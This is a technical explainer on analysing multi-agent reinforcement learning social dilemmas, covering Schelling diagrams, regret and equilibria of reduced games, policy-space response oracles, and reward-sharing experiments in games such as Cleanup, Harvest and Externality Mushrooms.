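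The slopes had changed since early training. After 500 episodes, in the agents' naive phase, each additional non-tagger lowered the returns of both taggers and non-taggers. After 3,000 episodes, in groups with more than five non-taggers, each additional one instead raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. A likely reason is that the newcomer competed with everyone for apples, but only the taggers could remove it, and they were not at risk from its beam. The condition in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* requires cooperation to benefit the others in every case, and refraining from tagging did not do so at either stage.

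Perolat and colleagues also drew diagrams comparing fast and slow players, agents with large and small networks, and agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9. The method works for any way of dividing policies into two groups, and each division produces a different reduced game from the same Markov game. An analyst can therefore use a diagram to see the incentive to be fast or to tag without deciding whether either counts as defection.

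### Cleanup and Harvest

For their five-player diagrams, Hughes and colleagues forced the behaviour they wanted by restricting what some agents could do. They conclude that the results "prove" both games are social dilemmas. The diagrams support this for the policies used to make them, but the restrictions fixed part of the result in advance.

This is easiest to see at the left end of the Cleanup diagram, where all five players are defectors. They can't clean, so they earn nothing, and $D(0)$ can't be above zero whatever they have learned. Selfish agents that were able to clean might earn more, which would raise $D(0)$ and could create or strengthen fear.

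In Harvest, cooperators were designed to leave apples in sparse areas unpicked, and the episodes tested whether the larger stock of apples made up for the loss.

Other researchers have used the diagrams to check modified versions of these games. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* used them because its human players and artificial agents played Cleanup with different settings, and comparing them would have meant little if only one version had been a dilemma. Kong and colleagues found greed without fear in a four-player Cleanup on a small map and in a game where players clear snowdrifts for everyone's benefit. They found only fear in a four-player stag hunt, and both greed and fear in the Coin Game.

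A diagram can also cover a shorter period than the whole episode. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* if defecting always gives the highest return over the next few steps, even though it hurts the group later. In a simple version of the short-run diagram, a cooperator earns $c$ and a defector earns a larger amount $d$, regardless of the others. Now suppose that agents dislike earning more than the group's average, with strength $\alpha$. In a large group of $N$ players, $x$ of whom cooperate, the average is $d - (d-c)x/N$, so the value of defecting falls to

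$$\tilde{D}(x) = d - \alpha\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}$$

This is below $c$ when $x/N > 1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, an agent prefers to cooperate once more than half the group does. The calculation offers one reason why this kind of aversion worked in Cleanup only when a large share of the group had it. However, it applies to the modified rewards the agents are trained on, and the game's own rewards still favour defection in the short run.

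### Language models in two roles

The most recent diagrams, from October 2026, come from Guo and colleagues, who gave copies of GPT-6-Luna either a cooperator's or a defector's prompt. They tested every number of cooperators from zero to five in OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, their hidden-rule versions of the two games. For each group composition, they ran three episodes of five trials, rotated the cooperator role among the agents, and averaged returns over the trials.

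In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators for every number of cooperating companions, so the game had both fear and greed. OpenCleanup had greed, because a defector with four cooperating companions earned more than a cooperator in a fully cooperative group. It had no fear, because apples grow only if someone cleans, so a lone cooperator earned more than a defector in a group of defectors. These are the same incentives as at the two ends of the five-player example above.

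The absence of fear is better evidence here than it would be if the defectors couldn't clean. Guo and colleagues' defectors were free to clean, but each member of an all-defector group still earned less than a lone cooperator did.

Because the role prompts set a goal, an agent can act differently depending on the other players' roles. A defector among four cooperators may never clean, while one among four defectors may clean a little. The defector's curve therefore shows the payoff to being selfish, and the gap between the curves is not simply the reward an agent loses by cleaning.

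Eighteen episodes per game is also a small sample, and each set of three covers only three of the tens of millions of combinations of map and hidden rules. Averaging over trials mixes early exploration with later play. In the paper's main OpenCleanup experiment, GPT-6-Luna spent 33% of its steps exploring in the first trial and 4% in later ones. The averaged payoff therefore partly reflects how fast agents work out the tools, and a diagram of the later trials alone would better show the incentives of agents that know the rules.

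### When policies with one label differ

A Schelling diagram plots payoffs against the number of cooperators, regardless of which players they are, so policies with the same label must have similar effects. Suppose that in the five-player example half the cooperative policies are skilled at cleaning and half are clumsy. A skilled cleaner earns 6 when it is the only cooperator, and a clumsy one earns −2. The average is 2, as in the table, so the diagram shows a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting when nobody else cooperates. But a player with the clumsy policy would do better to defect, which earns it 0.

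Companions with the same label can also differ in how well they work together. Two cleaners who work on separate stretches of river may produce far more apples than two who get in each other's way, yet both pairs count as $x=2$. Researchers can check for this by plotting individual policies alongside the average, or by redrawing the diagram with policies from other training runs. If the curves cross in a different place each time, the labels are too broad.

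Splitting a label into narrower ones costs more episodes. With $m$ options and $N$ interchangeable players, the number of group compositions is

$$\binom{N+m-1}{m-1}$$

For five players this gives 6 compositions with two options, 21 with three and 2,002 with ten. With three options, two curves are also no longer enough to draw the game, because it takes two numbers to describe the composition of the other players.

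### Unequal players

Players with the same policy may still differ in their rewards or abilities. *Fairness over Equality*, from February 2026, studied this in a ten-player Harvest where five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. In another version, all agents earned the same per apple, but five had a wider beam. In the paper, a dilemma is asymmetric if any of the payoffs R, P, S and T differs between two players while the dilemma conditions still hold for each of them.

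For more than two players, S is the payoff to a cooperator when all the others defect, and T is the payoff to a defector when all the others cooperate. The conditions therefore test only the two ends of a diagram. They also require a shared motive: either every player has greed or every player has fear. Some games in which everyone has a reason to defect fail this test. In the following game, the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

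| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 has greed but no fear, and player 2 has fear but no greed. If both cooperate, player 1 gains by defecting, and player 2 then does better to defect too. Once both defect, player 1 does better to cooperate, and player 2 then does better to cooperate as well. The game therefore has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. This can't happen in a two-player dilemma with equal players.

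*Fairness over Equality* drew separate cooperator and defector curves for each type of agent to check the incentives at intermediate levels of cooperation. It produced Harvest cooperators by stopping agents from using the beam or picking apples in sparse areas. In both versions of Harvest, both types got less reward from cooperating than from defecting. The version with unequal beams needed only three curves because cooperators never fire, which makes the two types of cooperator identical.

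The paper also tested a Coin Game in which one agent, after taking its partner's coin, caused only coins of its own colour to appear for 25 steps. Which of the two types did better depended on how much cooperation there was, and a single curve for both types would have hidden this.

Separate curves still don't show which of the other players are cooperating. For one agent in ten-player Harvest, zero to four others of its own type and zero to five of the other type may cooperate. That makes 30 combinations, while an axis that counts all cooperators together has only 10 points. Which type cooperates may matter little when the types differ only in what an apple is worth to them, since restraint by either type leaves the same apples on the map. It could matter a lot when some agents have a wider beam, because a wide-beam defector can remove more rivals than a standard one. In that case the researcher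 should vary the number of cooperators of each type separately, or at least report how many of each type every group contained.

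## Is an equilibrium of the reduced game an equilibrium of the full game?

A pair of policies is an equilibrium of the reduced game if neither player can gain by switching to another policy in the table. In the full game, a player can also switch to policies that nobody has trained, so the same pair may not be an equilibrium there. To check, an analyst has to measure how much a player could gain by switching to a policy outside the table.

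### Regret

The *regret* of player $i$ is the most it could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If $\Pi_i$ is the set of all policies open to player $i$, its regret under the joint policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i' \in \Pi_i} V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})} - V_i^{\pi}$$

Regret can't be negative, because keeping the current policy is always an option. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero. If no player's regret exceeds $\epsilon$, the joint policy is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium. Regret is defined for one player changing its policy alone, so it has no direct meaning for a group in which a single program controls every agent.

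A reduced game replaces $\Pi_i$ with a small set $X_i$. Taking options away can lower a maximum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, so

$$\max_{\pi_i' \in X_i} V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})} - V_i^{\pi} \;\le\; \rho_i(\pi)$$

Apart from sampling error, regret measured among a few policies can therefore understate regret in the full game but never overstate it. If a player can gain by switching to another policy in the table, the joint policy is not an equilibrium of either game. Even if no player can, it may still not be an equilibrium of the full game, because a player might gain by switching to a policy outside the table.

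### Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, and both know the number of rounds. An analyst reduces the game to two policies, "always cooperate" and "always defect", and adds up the payoffs.

A second analyst uses tit-for-tat as the cooperative policy, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The defector gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13.

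| Cooperative policy | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Reduced game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 13 | 10 | −17 | 1 | Stag Hunt |

The full game is the same in both rows, but the reduced game depends on which cooperative policy the analyst sampled. A behaviour metric gives tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation the same score if their partners always cooperate. Leibo and colleagues' procedure averages over such differences. If a share $x$ of the cooperative set plays tit-for-tat and the rest always cooperates, the average T is $40 - 27x$. Greed disappears once $x$ passes 37%, and the averaged matrix becomes a Stag Hunt.

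The second reduced game also has an equilibrium that the full game lacks. When both players use tit-for-tat, each gets 30, and a player who switched to constant defection would get only 13. In the full game, however, a player could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 27 + 4 = 31 because the partner has no round left to retaliate. No policy does better against tit-for-tat, since defecting earlier loses more than it gains. Defecting in the last two rounds, for example, earns 24 + 4 + 1 = 29. Each player's regret is therefore 0 in the reduced game and 1 in the full game.

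Mutual defection is an equilibrium of both reduced games and of the full game, because a player facing a constant defector gets 1 per round by defecting and 0 by cooperating. *Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games* (2021) notes that constant defection is also the subgame-perfect equilibrium of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The policies therefore remain best responses from every point in the game, including points the players would reach only by mistake.

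This example depends on the number of rounds being known. If each round instead had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the game would last ten rounds on average, and the expected totals for tit-for-tat and constant defection would still be exactly 30, 9, 13 and 10. But no round would be certain to be the last, and mutual tit-for-tat would be an equilibrium of the full game. A player who defected once and then cooperated would expect 28.3, less than the 30 it would get by cooperating throughout. Two full games can therefore reduce to the same payoff matrix even though the same pair of policies is an equilibrium in only one of them.

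The agents' observations matter for the same reason. A memoryless agent that sees only part of the map and has no clock can't wait until the last step to defect. Researchers who report regret should therefore specify which policies the players may use, such as any policy or only those that a network of a given design can represent.

One way to avoid depending on the sampled policies is to define a dilemma by the equilibria of the full game. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the *price of anarchy*, which is the highest total return the players could achieve divided by their total return at the worst equilibrium. A Markov game is a dilemma if this ratio is above 1. In the ten-round game, the best total is 60 and the equilibrium total is 20, so the ratio is 3 whether or not the sampled policies include tit-for-tat. However, the analyst has to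 know the worst equilibrium of the full game, and nobody can compute it for a game like Gathering.

### When the equilibrium is the worst choice in the table

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) gives a small example in which the error is much larger than one point of regret out of 30. Two players each choose among three policies, and whatever one gains the other loses. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

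| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Policy 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the analyst has found only policies 1 and 2. Policy 2 is then better against either policy, so the reduced game has one equilibrium, in which both players use policy 2. In the full game, either player could gain 5 by switching to policy 3. The next table shows the true regrets for all four combinations in the reduced game.

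| Policies used | First player's regret | Second player's regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 and 2 (the equilibrium) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The only combination of policies that is an equilibrium of the reduced game has the largest total regret in the full game. This ranking depends partly on adding the players' regrets, as Wang and colleagues do. Wellman and colleagues use the largest regret of any one player, and by that measure the equilibrium scores 5, which is better than the 6 of the two mismatched pairs. By both measures, the pair in which both players use policy 1 is the closest to an equilibrium of the full game, although it is not an equilibrium of the reduced game.

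Adding policies doesn't necessarily help at first. Wellman and colleagues describe a symmetric game with four policies in which the analyst adds policies 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order and finds the equilibrium each time. The true regret of that equilibrium rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then falls to 0 once policy 4 is added. Policy 4 is the best response to policy 1, so an analyst who had looked for a best response after the first step would have added it next and reached the full game's equilibrium at once.

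### Adding best responses

*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, turns this search for missing policies into a routine. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, describe it as a loop:

1. Start with one or more policies for each player, and estimate the payoffs of every combination by playing them.
2. Solve the reduced game, for example by finding a Nash equilibrium.
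3. For each player in turn, freeze the other players at that solution and train a new policy to earn as much as possible against them. If the solution is randomised, draw the others' policies afresh for each training episode.
4. Add the new policies to the table, play the missing combinations, and go back to step 2.

The loop stops when the new policies gain less than some threshold or the computing budget runs out. "Oracle" here means a procedure that supplies a response. The original version usually uses deep reinforcement learning for this, while *Code-Space Response Oracles* uses a language model.

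Suppose the analyst returns to the ten-round game, starts from tit-for-tat and constant defection, and always picks the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. The best response to tit-for-tat defects only in round 10. Once this policy is added to the table, two players who both use it get 28 each, and neither can gain by going back to tit-for-tat. The best response to this new policy defects from round 9, and each later best response defects one round earlier.

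| Latest policy added | Equilibrium chosen | Payoff to each | Best response earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both play tit-for-tat | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Defects from round 10 | Both defect from round 10 | 28 | 29 | 1 |
| Defects from round 9 | Both defect from round 9 | 26 | 27 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Defects from round 3 | Both defect from round 3 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Defects from round 2 | Both always defect | 10 | 10 | 0 |

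After nine additions by the loop, mutual defection is the only equilibrium left in the reduced game, and it is also an equilibrium of the full game because no policy there can improve on it. Regret is a poor guide to how much an equilibrium is worth to the players. A player can gain at most one point by deviating from mutual tit-for-tat, which has a payoff of 30, while the exact equilibrium has a payoff of 10. To predict what learning agents will do, an analyst has to ask whether they would detect a gain of one point in 30.

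The steps in the table assume that each new policy plays tit-for-tat until it starts to defect. Training alone doesn't guarantee this. A policy that cooperates unconditionally for nine rounds and then defects also earns 31 against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat never defects first, so the new policy's score doesn't depend on whether it would retaliate. A constant defector would earn 37 against this policy. If it were the first trained response, mutual defection would immediately become the only equilibrium without randomisation. Different best responses to the same training partner can therefore lead to different reduced games.

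In games with finitely many policies, the loop always ends at an equilibrium of the full game if it solves each table exactly and finds a true best response every time. This exact version, called double oracle, is older than PSRO. In the worst case, it has to add every policy in the game. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that double oracle can need exponentially many steps in partially observable games, a class that includes Gathering. In practice, researchers stop long before that and report the regret at that point.

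The table also grows at every step. With five players and ten policies each, it has 100,000 combinations, or fewer if the players are interchangeable. Checking a single candidate equilibrium in which no player randomises takes much less work, since the analyst needs only the payoffs for that candidate and for the 45 combinations in which one player switches policy.

While the payoff table is still incomplete, training new policies against an approximate equilibrium can work better than training against an exact one. In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) start with equal probabilities for all policies in the table and gradually shift probability towards those that earn more than average. They stop when regret within the table falls below a threshold, before reaching an equilibrium. In their experiments, these approximate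 solutions tended to have lower regret in the full game than exact equilibria of the same tables, and training against them led to faster progress. Their games were poker and board games such as Hex, Connect Four and Go, so the evidence for social dilemmas is indirect.

### A trained response gives only a lower bound

The loop measures regret by how much the newly trained policy gains over the current one. If the new policy earns 31 and the current one earns 30, regret is at least 1. If the best policy that training finds earns only 29, regret may still be positive, because training may have missed a policy that earns more than 30. This is a serious possibility in games where agents have trouble learning some behaviours.

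Bighashdel and colleagues call a joint policy a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* when such a search finds no profitable change. A larger network or a longer training run might still have found one. A paper that claims an equilibrium on this basis should therefore describe the search, including the number and length of the response's training runs, the size of the network and whether the response could use memory. It also helps to start some runs from policies that already behave differently, such as a trained hunter in a game where everyone forages, because training from scratch may never reach them.

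Some researchers skip the training and measure regret against a large pool of existing policies. Wang and colleagues tested this shortcut in Leduc poker, a game small enough to compute exact best responses. They ran three versions of the loop three times each and pooled the resulting policies, which gave each player 1,350. Joint policies with high true regret often had low regret against the pool. The ranking of the three versions was also wrong, because the one that trains against an even mixture of all earlier policies had the highest true regret but the lowest regret against the pool. A typical analysis of a social dilemma uses only a handful of policies, far fewer than 1,350.

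An upper bound has to cover every policy, including those that nobody has found. Once the other players' policies are fixed, player $i$ faces a single-agent problem, and if that problem is small enough, exact planning can solve it and supply the bound. Otherwise, the rules of the game may limit what any policy can earn. In the ten-round game, no player can earn more than 40, so a player who already gets 30 has a regret of at most 10. This bound is of little use because the actual regret against tit-for-tat is 1.

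A trained response can also serve as an exploiter, to test how much the frozen partner loses. Regret counts only what the responder gains.

### Errors in the payoffs

Sampling error is a separate problem that adds to that of missing policies. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat and constant defection are deterministic, so one episode gives exact payoffs, and the remaining point of regret comes entirely from the missing policy.

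Noise can hide a true equilibrium as well as create a spurious one. With tit-for-tat in the table, mutual defection is an equilibrium only because P = 10 exceeds S = 9. If the agents sometimes acted at random, a small sampling error could put the estimate of P below that of S, and mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium of the estimated game.

Choosing among trained responses can introduce the same bias. If a researcher trains five equally good responses, measures each with a standard error of 0.25 and keeps the highest score, that score will be about 0.3 points too high on average. The apparent gain is then no longer a safe lower bound on regret. Measuring the chosen response again on a fresh set of episodes, and using only the new score, removes this bias.

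### Which equilibrium does the search find?

A reduced game can have several equilibria, and the loop trains against whichever one the analyst selects. In the ten-round example, selecting mutual defection at the start would have ended the search immediately, since no response to it earns more. Selecting mutual tit-for-tat also led to mutual defection, but only after the search had added nine more policies. In a Stag Hunt, where the full game may have both a good equilibrium and a bad one, the selection can change the result. A search that starts from defectors may correctly find zero regret but miss the better equilibrium.

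Bighashdel and colleagues treat this as a form of overfitting, in which the search finds one equilibrium without exploring the rest of the policy space. Repeating the loop with different starting policies and different rules for choosing an equilibrium gives some protection. Researchers can also train new policies for a different goal, such as the group's total reward. Wellman and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the goal steered the search towards equilibria with desired qualities. But a policy trained for the group's benefit isn't a best response for a selfish player, so the analyst still has to train a purely selfish response at the end to check whether the result is an equilibrium under the original rewards.

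Even when every search finds the same equilibria, others may exist. A paper should therefore report the equilibria found and the players' payoffs in each.

### Did the foragers in the gridworld Stag Hunt reach an equilibrium?

Yasir and colleagues conclude that the independent learners that settled on foraging had converged to a Nash equilibrium. They acknowledge that verifying this formally is often intractable, and offer empirical evidence instead. They argue that if the agents were not at the bad equilibrium, two foragers would average more than 2 points each. Both averaged slightly less, and the researchers take this as a sign that the agents only hurt themselves when they deviate.

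This argument doesn't work as it stands. The averages come from two fixed policies playing each other, so they don't show what a different policy would have earned. In the ten-round game, two tit-for-tat players always earn 30 each, but that average doesn't show that another policy would earn 31 against tit-for-tat. Yasir and colleagues did not train a best response to the foragers, and the only alternative in their payoff matrix is the policy trained to hunt.

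The rules of the game provide a better argument. Each agent gets only one reward per episode. A plant gives 2 points, and the only larger reward is 25 for a shared catch. So no policy can earn more than 2 against a partner that never enters the stag's square, and the foragers were already earning close to that.

| Variant | Average payoffs of two foragers | Most each could gain if its partner never enters the stag's square |
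|---|---|---|
| FFR | 1.98 and 1.99 | 0.02 and 0.01 |
| RFR | 1.93 and 1.89 | 0.07 and 0.11 |
| RRR | 1.95 and 1.87 | 0.05 and 0.13 |

This bound covers every possible policy, so it is much stronger evidence than a failed attempt to train a better policy. But it holds only if the partner stays off the stag's square, which the trained foragers didn't always do. An average below 2 means that an agent sometimes met the stag alone and lost a point. If two foragers never caught the stag together, their averages imply that each met it alone in 0.3% to 4.3% of episodes. In FFR, one forager averaged 2.02 against a hunter, which is possible only if the two occasionally caught the stag together.

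A cleverer policy could try to be there when its partner would otherwise meet the stag alone. It would gain 23 points each time it got a shared catch instead of a plant. If it managed this every time, it would gain about 1 point per episode in RRR, the worst case. This is a rough estimate rather than a strict limit, because a new policy might change how often its partner lands on the stag. Such a gain would also be very hard to achieve. The trained hunters averaged between 0.24 and 0.59 against foragers, well below the score from foraging. The claim is therefore probably close to correct, in that the foragers were near an equilibrium, though for a different reason from the one in the paper.

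The evidence that mutual hunting, the other equilibrium of the same matrix, is an equilibrium of the full game is much weaker. In RFR, a hunter averaged 10.76 with a hunting partner. The rules allow up to 25, which is 14.24 more. A policy that hunts more skilfully might earn considerably more against the same partner, in which case the hunters were not at an equilibrium of the full game.

Exact planning could settle both cases. For each of the 300 ways to place two plants on the 5 × 5 grid, the two agents and the stag can occupy 15,625 combinations of squares. Even counting which agents are frozen, this is a small problem for a computer. If the partner's policy depends only on the current positions, the solution would give the exact best response to it, and therefore the true regret of both foragers and hunters.

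## Did the agents follow their incentives or fail to learn the alternative?

Agents that rarely fire in Gathering may have nothing to gain by removing each other, or they may never have learned to hit a moving target. Wolves that hunt alone in Wolfpack may do so because it earns more reward, or because they haven't learned to reach the prey together. In principle, regret distinguishes the two explanations, since it is zero unless the agent has missed a better policy.

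Analysts can rarely compute regret exactly, and zero regret doesn't explain why a group does badly. *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du et al., 2023) gives the example of two players who each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If both choose at random, each averages 0.5 and neither can gain by changing alone. Their interests never conflict, so the bad result is purely a failure to coordinate.

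### Changing the learner but not the game

In their third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the rules of Gathering and Wolfpack the same but varied the agents' discount factor, the number of past steps each agent stored and learned from (100,000 or 1,000,000), and the size of the network. Defection here means firing more often in Gathering and hunting alone more often in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
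|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| More stored experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor fired more. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because a hit brings reward only later, through the apples the attacker collects while its rival is gone. Where apples reappeared almost at once, even these agents didn't learn to fire, since they had nothing to gain. We would expect both results if the agents followed their incentives, because the discount factor is part of the objective an agent maximises. Leibo and colleagues don't explain the same effect in Wolfpack.

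Stored experience and network size are not part of the agent's objective, so they can affect its behaviour only through learning. Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent with more stored experience learns more about its partner's behaviour. In Gathering, this improves dodging more than aiming, and in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together. But one agent's learning also changes the other's incentives. An agent may fire less because its rival has become better at dodging, which makes firing less worthwhile.

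Network size has opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack, which fits Leibo and colleagues' view that attacking is the harder skill in Gathering and hunting together is the harder skill in Wolfpack. A small network may therefore produce peaceful agents in Gathering and selfish ones in Wolfpack.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports only how often agents fired, not how often they hit. Giving both players larger networks also changes the incentives, because each faces a more dangerous rival. An analyst could avoid this by enlarging one player's network and freezing its rival's policy. Each possible policy would then earn the same payoff regardless of network size, so a higher share of shots on target would suggest greater skill.

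*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar comparison with 900 agents that share one network and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. With fixed payoffs, agents that had explored more during training cooperated less when tested afterwards. Larger networks and more stored experience increased cooperation when exploration was low, but neither prevented cooperation from collapsing when exploration was high.

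The paper concludes that incentives alone can't explain the collapse. The payoff table was constant, but exploration also affects what a policy earns. A neighbour that acts at random more often is less likely to return cooperation, so cooperating may have been worth less during training.

### Sharing rewards until agents cooperate

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, keep the learning method fixed and change the incentives by known amounts. They use *reward exchange*, in which each of $N$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return in the original game, its return after the exchange is

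$$V_i' = s\,V_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} V_j$$

With $s = 1$, agents are fully selfish. With $s = 1/N$, every agent receives the group's average, so they all have the same goal. The *self-interest level* $s^*$ is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation still pays for each of them, whatever the others do:

$$s^* = \max\left\{\, s \;:\; V_i'^{(\pi^C,\,\pi_{-i})} > V_i'^{(\pi^D,\,\pi_{-i})} \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } \pi_{-i} \right\}$$

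Here each of the other players also follows either a cooperative or a defecting policy. A high value means a little sharing is enough to resolve the dilemma.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, a player whose partner cooperates gets $3s + 3(1-s) = 3$ by cooperating and $4s$ by defecting, so cooperating gives more if $s$ is below 3/4. If the partner defects, cooperating gives $4(1-s)$ and defecting gives 1, so the same condition holds. The self-interest level is therefore 3/4. For the Chicken and Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier, it is 2/3.

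Nobody can check every policy in a Markov game, so the 2025 paper estimates $s^*$ by training agents in three games from the Melting Pot suite: Commons Harvest and Clean Up, each with seven players, and Externality Mushrooms, with five. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one agent alone, then add agents one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent learns only from its own reward.
2. Continue training the complete group while lowering $s$ in stages.
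3. Repeat the training with five random seeds, and find the value of $s$ with the highest average group reward.
4. Use Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference, to find which other values of $s$ did significantly worse. The estimate is the largest $s$ that did not, with a p-value threshold of 0.1.

Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. Each agent had its own network with memory and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

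Adding other players gradually is a curriculum meant to teach the agents how the game works before they play in a full group. Clean Up needed further changes because pollution normally builds up faster than one agent can remove it. Willis and colleagues slowed the growth of pollution and apples in smaller groups, and began with an agent that could already clean and harvest.

By the end of step 1, the agents had learned to act selfishly in a full group. Willis and colleagues chose this starting point because it is difficult. If selfish agents become cooperative in every run at a given value of $s$, learning probably leads to cooperation from other starting points too.

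In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept their apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. The agents in these larger groups had previously harvested sustainably, so inability probably doesn't explain the result. Each agent keeps the whole benefit of an extra apple but bears a smaller share of the lost regrowth as the group gets larger.

The next table shows the average group reward near the estimated levels. The second column shows how much an agent's own apple counts relative to one that another agent eats.

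| Share kept ($s$) | Weight on own apple | Commons Harvest reward | p-value | Clean Up reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | Best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | Best |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 1.33 | – | – | 4,313 | 0.17 |

The estimates are $0.29 \le s^* < 0.33$ for Commons Harvest and $0.25 \le s^* < 0.29$ for Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, agents cooperated when their own apples counted 2.5 times as much as other agents' apples, but not when they counted three times as much.

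The difference between the two games depends on the p-value threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.1, $s = 0.29$ would no longer count as significantly worse in Clean Up, and both games would have the same estimate. Noisy results also tend to raise the estimate, because they make it harder to show that a high value of $s$ did worse.

Longer training may also explain part of the recovery, because the agents reached lower values of $s$ only after more training. The group that Perolat and colleagues studied recovered from overharvesting with longer training alone. A control group kept at $s = 1$ for the same number of extra episodes would show how much of the recovery was due to sharing.

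Willis and colleagues ran a partial check by putting agents that had only trained alone straight into a full group. These agents did not reach cooperation at $s = 1$, but they did at $s^*$ and, more slowly, at a value slightly above it. The self-interest level is therefore an estimate of how much sharing is needed to bring a group out of selfish behaviour, rather than a limit above which agents can't learn to cooperate.

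Commons Harvest also provides a clear case of failed coordination. At $s = 0.14$, the seven agents together earned less than one agent had earned alone. They shared a single goal, so a conflict of interest cannot explain the shortfall. All seven would have been better off if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. The best group reward in the table is therefore below what the game allows, and the "fully cooperative" standard is only the best that these learners achieved.

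Willis and colleagues checked the incentives by drawing Schelling diagrams from 225 episodes for each number of cooperators. In Commons Harvest, defectors earned more than cooperators however many others cooperated, and each additional cooperator raised the group's total. Clean Up was also a dilemma. Both cooperators and defectors cleaned the river, but cooperators usually started cleaning at a lower level of pollution.

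### A game that only looked like a dilemma

In Externality Mushrooms, players eat mushrooms of four colours:

- A red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it.
- A green mushroom gives 2, divided equally among all players.
- A blue mushroom gives 3, divided equally among everyone except the eater.
- An orange mushroom destroys red ones and costs the eater 0.1.

With five players, a green mushroom gives its eater a reward of only 0.4 and takes five steps to digest, while a red one is digested immediately. Agapiou and colleagues call the game a "collective action problem and social dilemma", and the rewards seem to support this.

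However, the group's total reward fell slightly as agents shared more of their rewards. Willis and colleagues then drew a Schelling diagram, using agents from the curriculum as cooperators. The defectors were new agents trained in the full game from the start, and they ate almost only red mushrooms.

The group's total was highest with one defector and four cooperators. This violates Willis and colleagues' definition of a dilemma, which requires the total to rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation. Individual agents also generally earned more by cooperating. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats a green one later receives a share of the green ones that others eat.

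Both kinds of agent had learned only from their own rewards, so the defectors were as selfish as the cooperators but worse at serving their own interests. PPO had difficulty connecting a green mushroom with rewards that arrived many steps later. The curriculum made this easier because a green mushroom gives a lone player 2, twice as much as a red one, and gives each player in a pair 1. Agents could learn to eat green mushrooms while the immediate reward was high, and discover the delayed benefit as the group grew.

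The broken condition alone would not have shown that selfishness was harmless. In a three-player game described in the 2023 paper, each player gets 2 if all cooperate. If one defects, that player gets 4 and the others get 1.5 each, so the total rises from 6 to 7. This game breaks the same condition, yet the players have a strong motive to defect. It counts as a dilemma under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, which allows the group to do best with some defectors. The evidence for a learning failure in Externality Mushrooms is that the red-eaters could have raised their own rewards by switching.

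The diagram still compares only two sets of trained policies. A more skilful selfish agent might eat enough green mushrooms to keep them growing and then switch to red. If that agent earned more than the cooperators at the other players' expense, the game could be a dilemma after all.

### Testing ability separately

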